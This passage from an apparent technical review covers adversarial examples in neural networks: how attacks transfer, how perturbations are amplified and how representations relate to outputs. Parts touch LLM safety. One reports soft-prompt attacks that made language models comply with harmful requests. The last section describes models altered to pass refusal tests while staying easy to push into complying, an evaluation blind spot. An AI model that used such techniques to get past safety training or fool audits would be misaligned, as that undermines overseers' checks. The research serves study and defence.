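In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) distinguish data-space attacks, which change the input, from representation-space attacks, which add a perturbation directly to the activations at some layer. The remaining layers then process the perturbed activations. By this definition, feature adversaries are data-space attacks because the attacker changes only the pixels, even though the goal is to copy a representation. Whether an attack achieves representation-space success is a separate question, which depends on where the perturbed input ends up in representation space.

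The two-unit network described earlier, whose activations are the cat score and the dog score, shows why the difference matters. In that network, a perturbation moved a cat picture from (6, 4) to (5, 5.2). Suppose a second network computes the same function with the two units swapped, so the cat picture produces (4, 6). The perturbed picture then produces (5.2, 5), and the second network also classifies it as a dog. But adding the first network's change in activations, (−1, +1.2), to (4, 6) gives (3, 7.2), which the second network classifies as a cat by a wider margin than before.

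Gupta and colleagues prove a general version for networks with one output, f(x) = w·φ(x). A second network with representations Q⁻¹φ(x) and weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix, gives the same output for every input. Cain described this freedom to change coordinates. Any change to the input therefore changes both outputs equally, but adding δ directly to the representation shifts the first network's output by w·δ and the second's by w·Qδ, which are generally different.

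If Q is a random rotation or reflection, the effect of the strongest direct attack on the first network is as likely to help as to harm when applied to the second. The typical size of this effect is √(2/(πH)) times that on the first network, where H is the number of units, or about 3.5% for 512 units.

Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting point. They optimised a single perturbation to move 20 images from one class to another, applied either to the pixels or to the representation at one of four layers. The pixel perturbations worked almost as well on new networks as on the ones used to make them. The layer perturbations worked on the original networks but mostly failed on the others, succeeding occasionally at the first layer tested.

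The perturbation limits ranged from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the smallest is eight times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. A change that large could add visible features of the wrong class, which any network might recognise. The experiment may therefore overstate how well subtle perturbations transfer.

A change made directly to one network's representations can also work on another network when the two use similar coordinates. Gupta and colleagues attacked language models with soft prompts, which are learned lists of numbers placed before the representation of the user's text. The attacks made a model comply with harmful requests, but mostly failed on independently trained models. They did transfer among 13 versions of one Llama 3 model, each trained further on different data. The average cosine similarity between the versions' representations of the same text was above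 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently trained models.

Some independent models scored as high as 0.99 on centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of how similar two sets of representations are. CKA ignores rotations, so it can be high even when applying the same change directly to the second model would have no useful effect. Cosine similarity between the representations of matching inputs is more relevant for predicting whether these changes transfer.

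Changes to the input don't always transfer between networks either. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) proves that rotating the representation leaves the best attack directions in the input unchanged. But when networks' feature arrangements differed by more than a rotation, transfer fell from 98% to 33% and then to 5% as the arrangements diverged.

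Exact copies seem especially unlikely to carry over from one network to another. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes sparse, almost white images whose representations in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, are close to that of a chosen caption. The match transfers weakly to other encoders, and compression or cropping can disrupt it.

Attackers and defenders can reduce this dependence by optimising against several networks at once. *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* (2026) does this to protect anonymous voting on image generators, whose pictures form recognisable clusters in an encoder's representation space. The defence alters each picture slightly to move its representation toward that of another generator's picture, and it uses several encoders because the defender doesn't know which one an attacker will use.

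Changing a representation directly is also limited as evidence about adversarial inputs, because there may be no image that produces the altered activations. *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (2026) treats such changes as an accepted first step in showing a weakness, before checking whether any input can produce the same representation. Feature adversaries show that an input can do this on the network they are made on, since each one is an actual image.

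## How a small input change becomes a large internal change

In a feature adversary, the pixels barely change, but the representation moves most of the way to that of a different picture. This can happen because a few directions of change in the pixels have a large effect on the hidden layers, while most have hardly any.

### The amplification factor

The amplification factor of a perturbation is the displacement it causes at a layer, divided by the size of the change to the input:

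‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖ / ‖δ‖

Here φ(x) is the representation of x, and both lengths are Euclidean. If a perturbation of length 0.5 moves the representation by 10, the factor is 20.

When the perturbation δ is small enough, the network is close to linear around x, so φ(x + δ) ≈ φ(x) + Jδ, where J is the Jacobian of φ at x. The amplification factor is then about ‖Jδ‖/‖δ‖. This ratio is at most J's largest singular value, which it reaches when δ points along the corresponding right singular vector.

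Suppose a network takes in the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image and has 512 units in its penultimate layer. The Jacobian J then has at most 512 nonzero singular values, so at least 2,560 independent input directions have no effect on the representation, to a first approximation. If ten of the singular values are 20 and the other 502 are 0.5, the best attack has an amplification factor of 20, while random noise has a typical factor of about 1.2. The attack therefore moves the representation about 17 times as far as noise of the same length.

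Small weights can produce a large gain. Take one unit connected to all 3,072 inputs by weights of +0.02 or −0.02. If every input value shifts by 8/255 in the direction that raises the unit's value, the small effects add up and the value rises by 1.93. If the shifts have random signs, the effects mostly cancel and the typical change is 0.03. This accumulation of small effects is the core of Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation of adversarial examples.

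The factor, like displacement, depends on the typical size of a layer's activations, so the useful comparison is between an attack and noise at the same layer.

The Jacobian also describes only small changes. Sabour and colleagues found that one linear approximation at the source image couldn't account for copied representations. An attack can overcome this limit by working in steps. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations* (Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu, 2025) builds perturbations by repeatedly optimising combinations of right singular vectors. The attack is designed to put several chosen false classes at the top of the ranking in a set order. It uses the Jacobian of the class scores, so the result concerns amplification at the output, not at a hidden layer.

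### Small gains over many layers

A network's Jacobian is the product of its layers' Jacobians, so their stretching factors multiply. The table gives the total amplification when every layer stretches the perturbation by the same factor.

| Gain per layer | 10 layers | 20 layers | 50 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.005 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 6.7 | 117 |
| 1.2 | 6.2 | 38 | 9,100 |

If each layer enlarged a perturbation by a factor of 1.2, one at the usual L2 budget of 128/255 would grow to a displacement of about 19 after 20 layers. This growth comes from the weights, since ReLU never increases the distance between two sets of activations. A ResNet block adds the output of its layers to its input, so even if those layers scale a perturbation by only 0.1, the block can still enlarge it by a factor of up to 1.1.

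These totals are upper limits. Suppose one layer doubles the first activation and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer can double a perturbation, so the limit for the pair is 4, but together they leave every perturbation unchanged. To reach the full product, a perturbation must leave each layer in the direction that the next layer stretches most. An attack can search for an input direction that comes close to meeting this condition, whereas random noise is unlikely to lie in such a direction.

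### Amplification in successful and failed attacks

Shor, Fetaya and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers*, compared the internal effects of attacks that worked and attacks that failed. A weight-space classifier reads the parameters of a small network fitted to reproduce a picture, rather than the picture itself. The fitted network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its value. In these experiments, one set of weights served the whole dataset, and ten optimisation steps found 512 numbers that adapted it to each picture.

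The attacks changed each pixel of MNIST digits by up to 32/256. At each layer, Shor and colleagues measured the average difference between the activations for the original and perturbed digits. They call this difference amplification, although they don't divide it by the size of the input change. Comparing attacks is still informative because they all had the same budget. Amplification was about three times as large for successful attacks as for failed ones.

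We would expect this if an input has to move some distance to cross a boundary. It doesn't show that a threefold increase is enough, because some digits start much closer to the boundary than others.

In both groups, the difference fell almost to zero at the classifier's first layer and stayed low. In an ordinary network that Shor and colleagues used for comparison, the difference kept growing. They suggest that the fitting step reproduces the overall shape of a digit but not the fine pattern of the perturbation, so the pattern never reaches the classifier. Some of the drop could also reflect a difference in scale between the fitted network's activations and the classifier's, because Shor and colleagues report raw differences.

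A later test in the same paper limits what we can conclude from the low amplification. Gradients are hard to follow back through the fitting step, so ordinary attacks search poorly. The best of the team's own gradient attacks left the classifier with 70% accuracy at this budget. Accuracy fell to 8% when the team calculated gradients as if the fitting step passed its input through unchanged, which showed that there were harmful directions the earlier attacks had missed. Measured amplification depends on how well the attack searches, so a low value may only mean that the attack didn't find the directions the network stretches most.

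### Overlapping features

The Jacobian shows which directions a network stretches, but not why training makes the network stretch them. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) proposes one reason, first set out in 2025. A network often needs to represent more features than a layer has dimensions. It can do this by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition.

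If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, the representation is the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. Reading feature j from it, with directions of length 1, gives

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ)

where the sum covers all the other features. That sum is interference. It stays small on natural inputs because few features are active at once, but an attacker can choose a combination of features whose interference all pushes the same way.

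Stevinson and colleagues tested this in a toy model. Each input is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, mostly zeros, and each number counts as evidence for one class. The correct class is the one with the most total evidence. The network compresses the list, x, into m hidden units, h = Wₑx, then computes scores for k classes from them, where k is greater than m. Because the correct class can be recalculated for any input, an attack counts as successful only if it changes the prediction without changing the correct class.

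To raise the score of class t over class s as much as possible with a perturbation of fixed Euclidean length, the attacker should choose

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(wₜ − wₛ)

where wₜ and wₛ are the weight vectors that read the two scores. In the trained toy networks, each class's evidence enters the hidden layer along nearly the same direction that the network uses to read its score. The attack therefore changes the evidence for every class whose direction overlaps with wₜ − wₛ, including classes that have nothing to do with the intended error.

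Suppose a network has two hidden units and three classes. Class A has the direction (1, 0), B has (0, 1), and C has (0.71, −0.71), which points partly toward A and partly away from B. The best attack from B to A raises the evidence for C by more than it raises the evidence for A or lowers the evidence for B.

| Input | Evidence for A, B, C | Representation | Network's answer | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
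| Original | 0.5, 0.8, 0 | (0.5, 0.8) | B | B |
| Perturbed | 0.6, 0.7, 0.14 | (0.7, 0.6) | A | B |
| Ordinary member of A | 0.7, 0.6, 0 | (0.7, 0.6) | A | A |

The perturbation has a length of 0.2 and moves the representation by 0.28, an amplification factor of 1.4. If the network had three hidden units and the directions didn't overlap, the factor would be 1, and B would still be ahead, 0.66 to 0.64, after the best attack of the same length.

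The perturbed input and an ordinary member of A have exactly the same representation. Stevinson and colleagues argue that such attacks usually take inputs away from natural data, because natural inputs don't combine features in this way. In the example, the unusual combination would be visible in the input but not in the hidden layer, where compression has erased the difference, so a detector that used only this layer couldn't tell the two inputs apart.

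The arrangement of the directions matters as well as their number. If C pointed along (0.71, 0.71), it would overlap equally with A and B, so the best attack from B to A would not affect C.

### Tests of the superposition account

In the toy model, PGD found perturbations very close to the predicted ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 hidden units and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 hidden units. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the match would be close whether or not the features overlapped. The toy network is linear, so the predicted direction is the gradient of the score difference, and PGD follows gradients.

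Changing the amount of overlap is a better test. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many hidden units as classes, it learned directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. As they added classes, accuracy on attacked inputs fell steadily. The table gives that accuracy for networks with two and five hidden units.

| Hidden units | 1 class per unit | 2 classes per unit | 3 classes per unit | 4 classes per unit |
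|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

They also forced one class to stay at right angles to the rest, and attacks between the other classes then did not change the evidence for that class. In this model, at least, overlap is enough to make a network vulnerable.

For image classifiers, researchers inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores of a vision transformer, trained the model on CIFAR-10, and then attacked it. For each successful attack, they used gradients to estimate how the pixel changes affected each class's score. They also calculated the effect that overlap in the final weights would predict. They excluded the true and false classes from both calculations because an attack is designed to lower the true class's score and raise the false one's. In one attack that made the model classify a truck as a car,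 the perturbation also raised the score for ships and lowered the score for horses, much as predicted from the weights.

The table gives the correlation between the two lists, the average overlap between class directions (measured as absolute cosine similarity), and the accuracy under PGD with a budget of 2/255.

| Units in the narrow layer | Average overlap | Correlation | Accuracy under attack |
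|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 13.8% |

The correlation showed the same trend in a ResNet-50 and an MLP-Mixer, which have quite different designs. The trend also appeared without a narrow layer. Stronger weight decay, which penalizes large weights, reduced the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the representations from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

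The high correlations in the narrowest networks may result partly from having so few units. With two units, all ten class scores depend on the same two numbers, so a change that favors cars over trucks can affect the other scores in few ways other than the predicted one.

The last column is harder to reconcile with the idea that overlap at the end of the network causes most of the vulnerability, because overlap fell by four-fifths yet accuracy under attack hardly improved. The wider network was also much more accurate before the attack (89% compared with 58%), so PGD made it misclassify about 85% of the images it had got right, compared with about 80% for the narrowest network. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to show that low capacity alone doesn't explain the vulnerability, since resistance to blur and noise did improve with width. But the same figures are also evidence that something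 else makes the wider network vulnerable, which could be overlap in earlier layers, which they have examined only in a preliminary way, or a different mechanism. They describe superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause.

### When a second model decides what counts as small

Pixel distance is a natural way to limit how much an attack changes an image, but sentences have no equivalent. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, analyse attacks that use a reference model to set the limit instead. The attacker rewords a sentence so that its representation hardly moves in the reference model, which suggests that the meaning is the same, but moves as far as possible in the target model.

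Text changes in whole words, so they approximate small rewordings with a continuous vector u. Let J_M and J_P be the Jacobians of the target and reference models with respect to u. The squared displacement is then about uᵀAu in the target, where A = J_MᵀJ_M, and uᵀBu in the reference model, where B = J_PᵀJ_P. The attacker wants to make the first quantity as large as possible while keeping the second below η², the square of the budget. The solution satisfies

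Au = λBu

for the largest possible λ, called the top generalised eigenvalue. The greatest displacement is η√λ, so √λ is an amplification factor in which the reference model measures the size of the change.

Suppose one kind of rewording moves the target by 4 and the reference model by 2, and another kind, in an independent direction, moves them by 3 and 0.5. Although the first moves the target further, the second is more useful to an attacker who can move the reference model only by a fixed amount, because its ratio of target movement to reference movement is 6 instead of 2. If the two kinds don't interact in either model, λ is 6² = 36.

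A large displacement doesn't guarantee a different answer, because the representation could move parallel to the boundary. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore also calculate Σ, the squared movement toward the boundary that the best rewording achieves per unit of budget. If the representation starts at a distance γ from the boundary, the smallest budget that changes the answer is about

Z = γ/√Σ

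Z also avoids the coordinate problem that Cain described. Stretching the target's representation changes λ, but γ and √Σ change in the same proportion as long as the readout compensates.

The analysis was tested on FinBERT, which labels financial sentences as positive, negative or neutral, with a Sentence-BERT model as the reference. The test used 190 sentences that FinBERT classified correctly. λ was typically about 110 times as large as Σ when rewordings were modelled as gradual mixtures of words, and about 30 times as large with real paraphrases. Both are squared quantities, so the greatest displacement was roughly 11 times the greatest movement toward the boundary in the first case and 5 times in the second. The rewording that moves FinBERT's representation most therefore moves it mostly in directions that don't help an attack reach the boundary.

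Z was much more useful. It predicted which sentences had a paraphrase that changed FinBERT's answer within a typical budget, with an AUC of 0.91, and its rank correlation with the smallest budget that worked was 0.58. These figures may be optimistic, because Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculated Z from the same paraphrases they used to check its predictions. Z was also always too low. At the largest budgets, it implied that 97% of sentences were vulnerable, while the available paraphrases changed the answer for only 39%. Part of that gap comes from having few paraphrases (usually about 35 per sentence) and part from treating the network as linear.

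### How close the boundary is, and in how many directions

When the budget is pixel distance, Z estimates an image's distance to the nearest boundary. Paiton and colleagues measured that distance without assuming the network is linear. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. They also tried 100 random directions in the space these perturbations span.

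The distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next, with most of the growth in the first few. In ordinary networks, even the perturbations in the fiftieth direction were hard to see. The boundary also mostly stayed close between the chosen directions. Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are neither isolated points, as Szegedy and colleagues had suggested, nor the result of sharp spikes in the boundary.

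A single Jacobian can't explain so many directions. In a linear classifier with ten classes, only nine independent directions affect how the true class compares with its rivals, so an exact search of this kind would run out of directions after at most nine steps if pixel values had no limits. The boundary must therefore bend, and Paiton and colleagues confirmed this by measuring its curvature at the points they found. In ordinary networks, it curved away from the image on average, although at every point it curved toward the image in some directions and away in others.

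Adversarial training had a much larger effect than the choice of architecture. It moved the boundary farther away and flattened it, most of all in the directions that attacks use. Perturbations became visible at around the twentieth direction. Adversarial training also increased the variety of wrong classes near every kind of image except birds and ships.

A boundary can move away from an image because the network amplifies perturbations less or because the true class starts with a larger lead. Paiton and colleagues measured only distances between images, so their results can't distinguish these explanations. Engstrom and colleagues' experiment points to lower amplification, since copying a representation took far larger pixel changes after adversarial training. However, they used a different network and dataset.

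## When the representation changes class before the output, and when it does not

A network may classify a perturbed image of a truck as a bird while its internal representation is still among those of trucks, or it may still output "truck" after the representation has moved among those of birds. Researchers sometimes say that one change came before the other, which can mean at an earlier layer, at a smaller perturbation budget or at an earlier step of the attack.

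### Three meanings of "before"

- At an earlier layer: the perturbed truck is already closer to birds at layer 12 of a 20-layer network. This shows where in the network the change appears. It doesn't show that an attack could change layer 12 and leave the answer alone.
- At a smaller budget: an attacker perturbs the same truck with larger and larger budgets. If the representation joins the birds at 2/255 and the answer changes only at 4/255, then for some budgets the attack has representation-space success without output-space success.
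- At an earlier step of the attack: a 50-step PGD attack produces 50 successive images. The representation might join the birds at step 10 and the answer might change at step 15.

One image can give different results on the three tests. The representation of a perturbed truck image might resemble those of birds from layer 12 onward, but only at perturbation budgets that also change the model's output.

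It is easy to tell when the output has changed, because the predicted label is either the same or different. Representation-space success has no standard definition. Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, point out that it isn't clear when a perturbed representation is "too far" from the original. They propose several measures that need no class labels, including these:

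- Nearest-neighbour accuracy is the fraction of attacked images whose nearest natural neighbour is still their own original.
- Breakaway risk is the chance that an attacked image is closer to a randomly chosen other image than to its own original.
- Overlap risk concerns two images, each perturbed to resemble the other. It is the chance that the second image's perturbed version is closer to the first image than the first image's own perturbed version is.

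How successful an attack appears can depend on the measure. For MOCOv2, an image encoder trained without labels, nearest-neighbour accuracy was 0%, but breakaway risk was only 0.25%. These results are compatible because, in a set of 10,000 images, a risk of 0.25% means that about 25 other images are closer than the original, and a single closer image means the original is no longer the nearest. The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. Of the seven encoders with ordinary training, AMDIM had the highest breakaway risk and the lowest overlap risk.

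Anyone claiming that a perturbation succeeds in representation space therefore has to specify the layer and the measure. Even then, whether the claim holds may depend on the choice of coordinates, as in the pairs of equivalent networks that Gupta and colleagues analyse.

### How far a representation must move to change the output

At the penultimate layer, the condition for a changed output is exact. Let A be the true class and B a rival. The score margin is A's score minus B's:

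m = (w_A − w_B)·h + (b_A − b_B)

It is positive while the network prefers A. Suppose an attack moves the representation from h to h + Δ. The biases stay the same, so the new margin is m − (w_B − w_A)·Δ, and the network prefers B when

(w_B − w_A)·Δ > m

Dividing both sides by the length of w_B − w_A gives

component of Δ along (w_B − w_A) > m / ‖w_B − w_A‖

The right-hand side is the distance from h to the boundary between A and B. If the margin is 6 and the weight vectors' difference has length 2, the representation must move more than 3 units in the direction of that difference for B to overtake A. Moving 10 units at right angles to that direction would change both scores by the same amount, so A would stay ahead of B. Such a move could still put a third class ahead of A, since the output changes when the condition holds for any class other than A.

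*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (Evans and Tanner, 2026) uses the same margin to study changes to a network's weights. There, too, the answer changes when the loss of margin exceeds the original margin. For changes to the input, the quantity to measure is Δ·w for each class, which *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* uses to describe how an attack acts inside a network. Subtracting A's value from B's gives the left-hand side of the first inequality. Unlike a distance, this quantity stays the same under a change of coordinates, provided the readout's weights change to match.

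In the earlier two-class example, the means of classes A and B were (1, 1) and (9, 1), the boundary was at 4, and the output changed first. Suppose the boundary is instead at 6 and an attack moves an input from (1, 1) to (5.5, 1). The point is now 3.5 from B's mean and 4.5 from A's, its two nearest natural neighbours are both from B, and its average distance to B's members is smaller than to A's. By all three measures it has changed class, but the network still outputs "A" because the point is 0.5 short of the boundary.

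A point becomes closer to B's mean than to A's when it crosses another flat boundary, halfway between the means at 5. If the readout's boundary is at 6, points between 5 and 6 are closer to B's mean but are still classified as A. If it is at 4, the output changes first. In a real network the two boundaries can also be at an angle to each other, so the order depends on the path the attack takes. Papyan, Han and Donoho found that the nearest-mean rule and the readout come to agree as training continues past zero error, which should narrow the gap between the two boundaries.

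Being closer to B than to A is a weak condition by itself. If the attack had moved the input to (5.5, 20), the point would be 19.3 from B's mean and 19.5 from A's. The attack would count as a success by distance to the mean, even though the point would be far from every natural input.

### When the size of the displacement predicts the output

The flip condition implies that an attack aimed at the output should need less displacement than one that just moves the representation as far as possible. Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, compared the two kinds of attack on spectrograms, which are images of how a sound's frequencies change over time. Both attacks had the same budget and ran for ten steps. The output attack raised the classification loss, while the embedding attack maximised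 the average cosine distance between the original and perturbed representations.

The table shows the share of performance that two ordinarily trained networks kept under attack, where 1 means no loss. The attack budgets apply to standardised spectrogram values, so they aren't comparable with budgets for images.

| Budget | ConvNeXt, embedding attack | ConvNeXt, output attack | AudioProtoPNet, embedding attack | AudioProtoPNet, output attack |
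|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

At a budget of 0.01, the output attack destroyed almost all of the performance, while the embedding attack left most of it intact. At 0.05, both attacks did severe damage. Heinrich and colleagues' UMAP plots of the representations at 0.05 show that the embedding attack collapsed the clusters of bird species, while some of their structure survived the output attack. UMAP plots don't reliably preserve distances, and there are none for the smaller budgets, so we can't tell whether the embedding attack had already moved recordings into other species' clusters at 0.01.

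A comparison across layers also found that displacement was a poor guide to harm. *PASA-KV* (2026) attacks a model that generates actions from images. In each of 30 layers, it measures how far the attack moved the keys and values, two sets of activations that later computations use through attention. The rank correlation between displacement and how strongly the attack affected behaviour was 0.32 for keys and 0.53 for values. The correlation for values is moderate, but layers that moved more did not reliably cause more failures. *PASA-KV* suggests that the harm depends on how much of the change reaches the part of the model that generates actions.

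*Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) compares ordinary changes to a picture or question, such as rotation or rephrasing, in hundreds of cases where one change altered the model's answer and another did not. On average, the changes that altered the answer moved the activations more at every layer, though they may have been larger to begin with. This and the seemingly opposite result in *PASA-KV* can both be true, because *PASA-KV* compares layers, while this paper compares perturbations at the same layer.

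An attack may change a model's answer without leaving a recognisable sign of the false class inside the network. *Line of Sight* (2025) describes PGD attacks that changed a vision-language model's answer from one class to another. The researchers broke down the resulting change in activations with a sparse autoencoder, which describes activations as a combination of learned features. The change usually involved hundreds of features, and those that changed most seemed random. The researchers had hoped to find a few features related to the false class.

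The flip condition shows how this could happen. If 300 features each move the representation 0.02 units toward the boundary, together they move it 6 units, though no single feature stands out. The result may also be due to the autoencoder, because one trained on natural images may not describe attacked images well. The perturbations that worked with one prompt often failed with another.

### Accuracy and displacement in 48 small networks

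Ismalej and colleagues report that ranking defences by accuracy under attack can give the opposite order to ranking them by stability of the representation. They trained 48 small fully connected networks on 1,000 MNIST digits. Three had ordinary training, and 45 had adversarial training, one for each combination of three attacks, five budgets and three random starting points.

All three attacks take one step along the loss gradient but scale it differently. The L2 attack scales the gradient to a fixed Euclidean length. The L∞ attack scales it so that only the pixel with the largest gradient changes by the full budget, which makes it much weaker than FGSM.

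The researchers first tested each network against the attack used in its training. At the second-highest budget, the L∞-trained networks lost the least accuracy, 8.9 percentage points, compared with 18.6 for the FGSM-trained networks and 22.0 for the L2-trained ones. But averaged over all three attacks, the L∞-trained networks had the largest normalised displacement of any defence, and in them a perturbed digit was least likely to have its original among its ten nearest natural neighbours.

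The accuracy and displacement rankings come from different tests. In the accuracy ranking, the L∞-trained networks faced the easiest attack, while the displacement ranking was based on all three attacks. At this budget, the average Euclidean length of the perturbation was 1.33 for FGSM, 0.76 for L2 and 0.32 for L∞, although FGSM and L∞ had the same nominal limit of 16/255. The table gives accuracy when every network faces the same attacks.

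| Training | FGSM attack | L2 attack | L∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.6% | 43.0% | 76.6% |
| With FGSM | 72.1% | 66.8% | 86.6% |
| With L2 | 68.4% | 69.6% | 86.5% |
| With L∞ | 53.1% | 58.9% | 82.1% |

The L∞ defence is the weakest of the three by both accuracy and displacement. It is worst in every column at this budget and at the budgets just above and below it.

The two measures also agree when both use each network's own attack, at least for the two defences that can be compared directly. The L∞ defence looks better on both. In the original 64 dimensions of the penultimate layer, the normalised displacement was 0.07 for L∞-trained networks under the L∞ attack and 0.15 for FGSM-trained networks under FGSM. Ismalej and colleagues also attribute the disagreement to the choice of attack, and recommend reporting both kinds of measurement.

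Another problem is that the main results use distances in a three-dimensional M-PHATE embedding, and distances between the original activations appear only in an appendix. The earlier comparison of the two spaces showed that the embedding makes the neighbourhoods look much less stable than they are.

In the original space, 87% of the digits perturbed with FGSM at this budget still had their original as a near neighbour in the ordinarily trained networks. This is better evidence of a separation between representation and output than the ranking of defences is. The same attack reduced accuracy from 89% to 30%, so about 60% of the digits went from a right answer to a wrong one. At most 13% lost their original as a near neighbour, so at least 47% of all the digits changed their answer but stayed close to their originals. However, this measure doesn't record the class of the other neighbours,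 so a digit that began near the edge of its class could stay close to its original and still have mostly false-class neighbours.

The two training methods also reduced displacement and accuracy loss by different amounts. At the largest budget, FGSM lowered the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks by 85.6 percentage points. L∞ training made that drop 16% smaller and the displacement in the embedding 28% smaller. FGSM training made the drop 62% smaller and the displacement 50% smaller. One would expect such differences if part of the displacement runs parallel to the boundary, but the networks are small, the attacks take a single step, and the measurements don't separate movement along the boundary from movement across it.

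### Attacks on encoders that have no class output

Many image encoders are trained without classes. They turn a picture into a representation, and someone later adds a readout for classification, search or captioning. Until then there are no class scores, so an attack on the encoder can succeed only in representation space.

Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, attacked encoders in this way and measured the harm to several tasks. They first subtracted the average representation of a set of training images from each representation, because some encoders' representations all lie in roughly the same direction from the origin. They then used 50 steps of PGD to turn the perturbed image's centered representation as far as possible from the direction of the original's. The perturbations were small, typically changing the image by about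 2.5 colour levels out of 255.

The table shows results for a small version of DINOv2, a popular encoder that represents a picture with one vector for the whole image and one for each small patch. Segmentation assigns every pixel to a class, and its score measures how well the predicted and true areas overlap.

| Attack | Classification accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 |
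| On the whole-image vector | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| On the patch vectors | 0.1 | 11.6 |
| On the classification output | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| On the segmentation output | 40.6 | 9.2 |

The attack on the patch vectors used neither readout, yet it harmed each task almost as much as the attack designed for that task. The attack on the segmentation output harmed classification much less.

The flip condition suggests why an attacker might not need to know the readout. Suppose the attack reverses a centered representation z to −z, a displacement of −2z. If the readout is linear and has equal biases after centering, every score changes sign, every margin m becomes −m, and the class that scored highest now scores lowest. A real attack may not fully reverse the representation, but it would still lower the margin of whichever class originally scored highest.

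This might also help explain why the embedding attack on bird sounds was weak at small budgets. Heinrich and colleagues treated all negative cosine similarities as zero, so increasing the angle past 90 degrees did not improve their attack's objective. The two studies also differ in data, networks and budgets, so this is only a possibility.

The harm varied between tasks. Pulfer and colleagues attacked only SigLIP, the encoder in PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about pictures. PaliGemma's accuracy fell from 95.9% to 76.0% on yes-or-no questions and from 76.9% to 41.6% on questions whose answer was neither a number nor yes or no. Part of this difference must come from guessing, which works better with two possible answers.

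The harm also depended on later training of the encoder. Images made to attack the original DINOv2 encoder reduced a classifier's accuracy to 0.2%. After the researchers retrained the entire encoder for classification, accuracy on those images was 92.4%.

Petrov and Kwiatkowska perturbed pictures of cats to copy the representations of dog pictures, and the reverse, using only the MOCOv2 encoder. A linear classifier on top of the encoder then gave the label of the copied picture for 34% of the perturbed pictures after 3 attack steps, 63% after 10 and 76% after 50.

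In a separate test on other photographs, the median distance to the copied representation was 52% of its starting value after 10 steps and 21% after 50. Together, the two tests suggest that many labels change when the representation is only about halfway to its target, but nobody recorded both the distance and the label for the same image at each step.

In the geolocation systems studied in *Defending from GeoLocalization through Adversarial Road Trips*, representation and output are much harder to separate. Each system stores a gallery of representations with known coordinates. It computes the inner product between the photograph's representation and every entry, then returns the coordinates of the highest-scoring one. This is equivalent to a linear classifier whose weight vectors are the gallery entries. If the entries all have the same length, the highest-scoring entry is also the nearest,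 so the answer changes exactly when the nearest entry does.

A changed answer may still be nearly right. Before any attack, GeoCLIP placed 14.1% of photographs within 1 km of their true location and 83.8% within 2,500 km. FGSM with a budget of 2/255 reduced these figures to 6.6% and 55.4%. PGD with the same budget reduced them to 0.4% and 8.3%, and put 71.8% of the photographs within 1 km of a false location chosen in advance. GeoCLIP compares photographs with representations of coordinates, so an attacked photograph that it matches to a point in Rome does not necessarily have a representation close to those of natural photographs of Rome.

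### Safe answers from vulnerable representations

A language model's internal state and behaviour can diverge in a similar way. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "audit gap" for the difference between the safety that ordinary tests can certify and the vulnerability that appears when researchers intervene on the model. Ordinary tests check whether a model refuses harmful requests, but they don't measure how small an internal change would make it comply.

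To show that such a gap can exist, they modified three small open models to behave like the originals in ordinary use but to be vulnerable to changes in their activations. To compare each modified model with its original, they counted harmful answers to direct requests and applied a probe, a simple classifier trained on the original model's activations to tell refusals from compliant answers. They also counted harmful answers after a small, bounded change to the activations at one middle layer. The last row of the table gives the latent vulnerability score, which measures how much safety a model loses relative to the size of an internal change. Each cell gives the original model's result followed by the modified model's.

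| Measure | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to direct requests | 0% → 0% | 2% → 0% | 13% → 5% |
| Probe's separation of unsafe from safe answers (maximum 1) | 0.995 → 0.994 | 0.997 → 0.995 | 0.989 → 0.988 |
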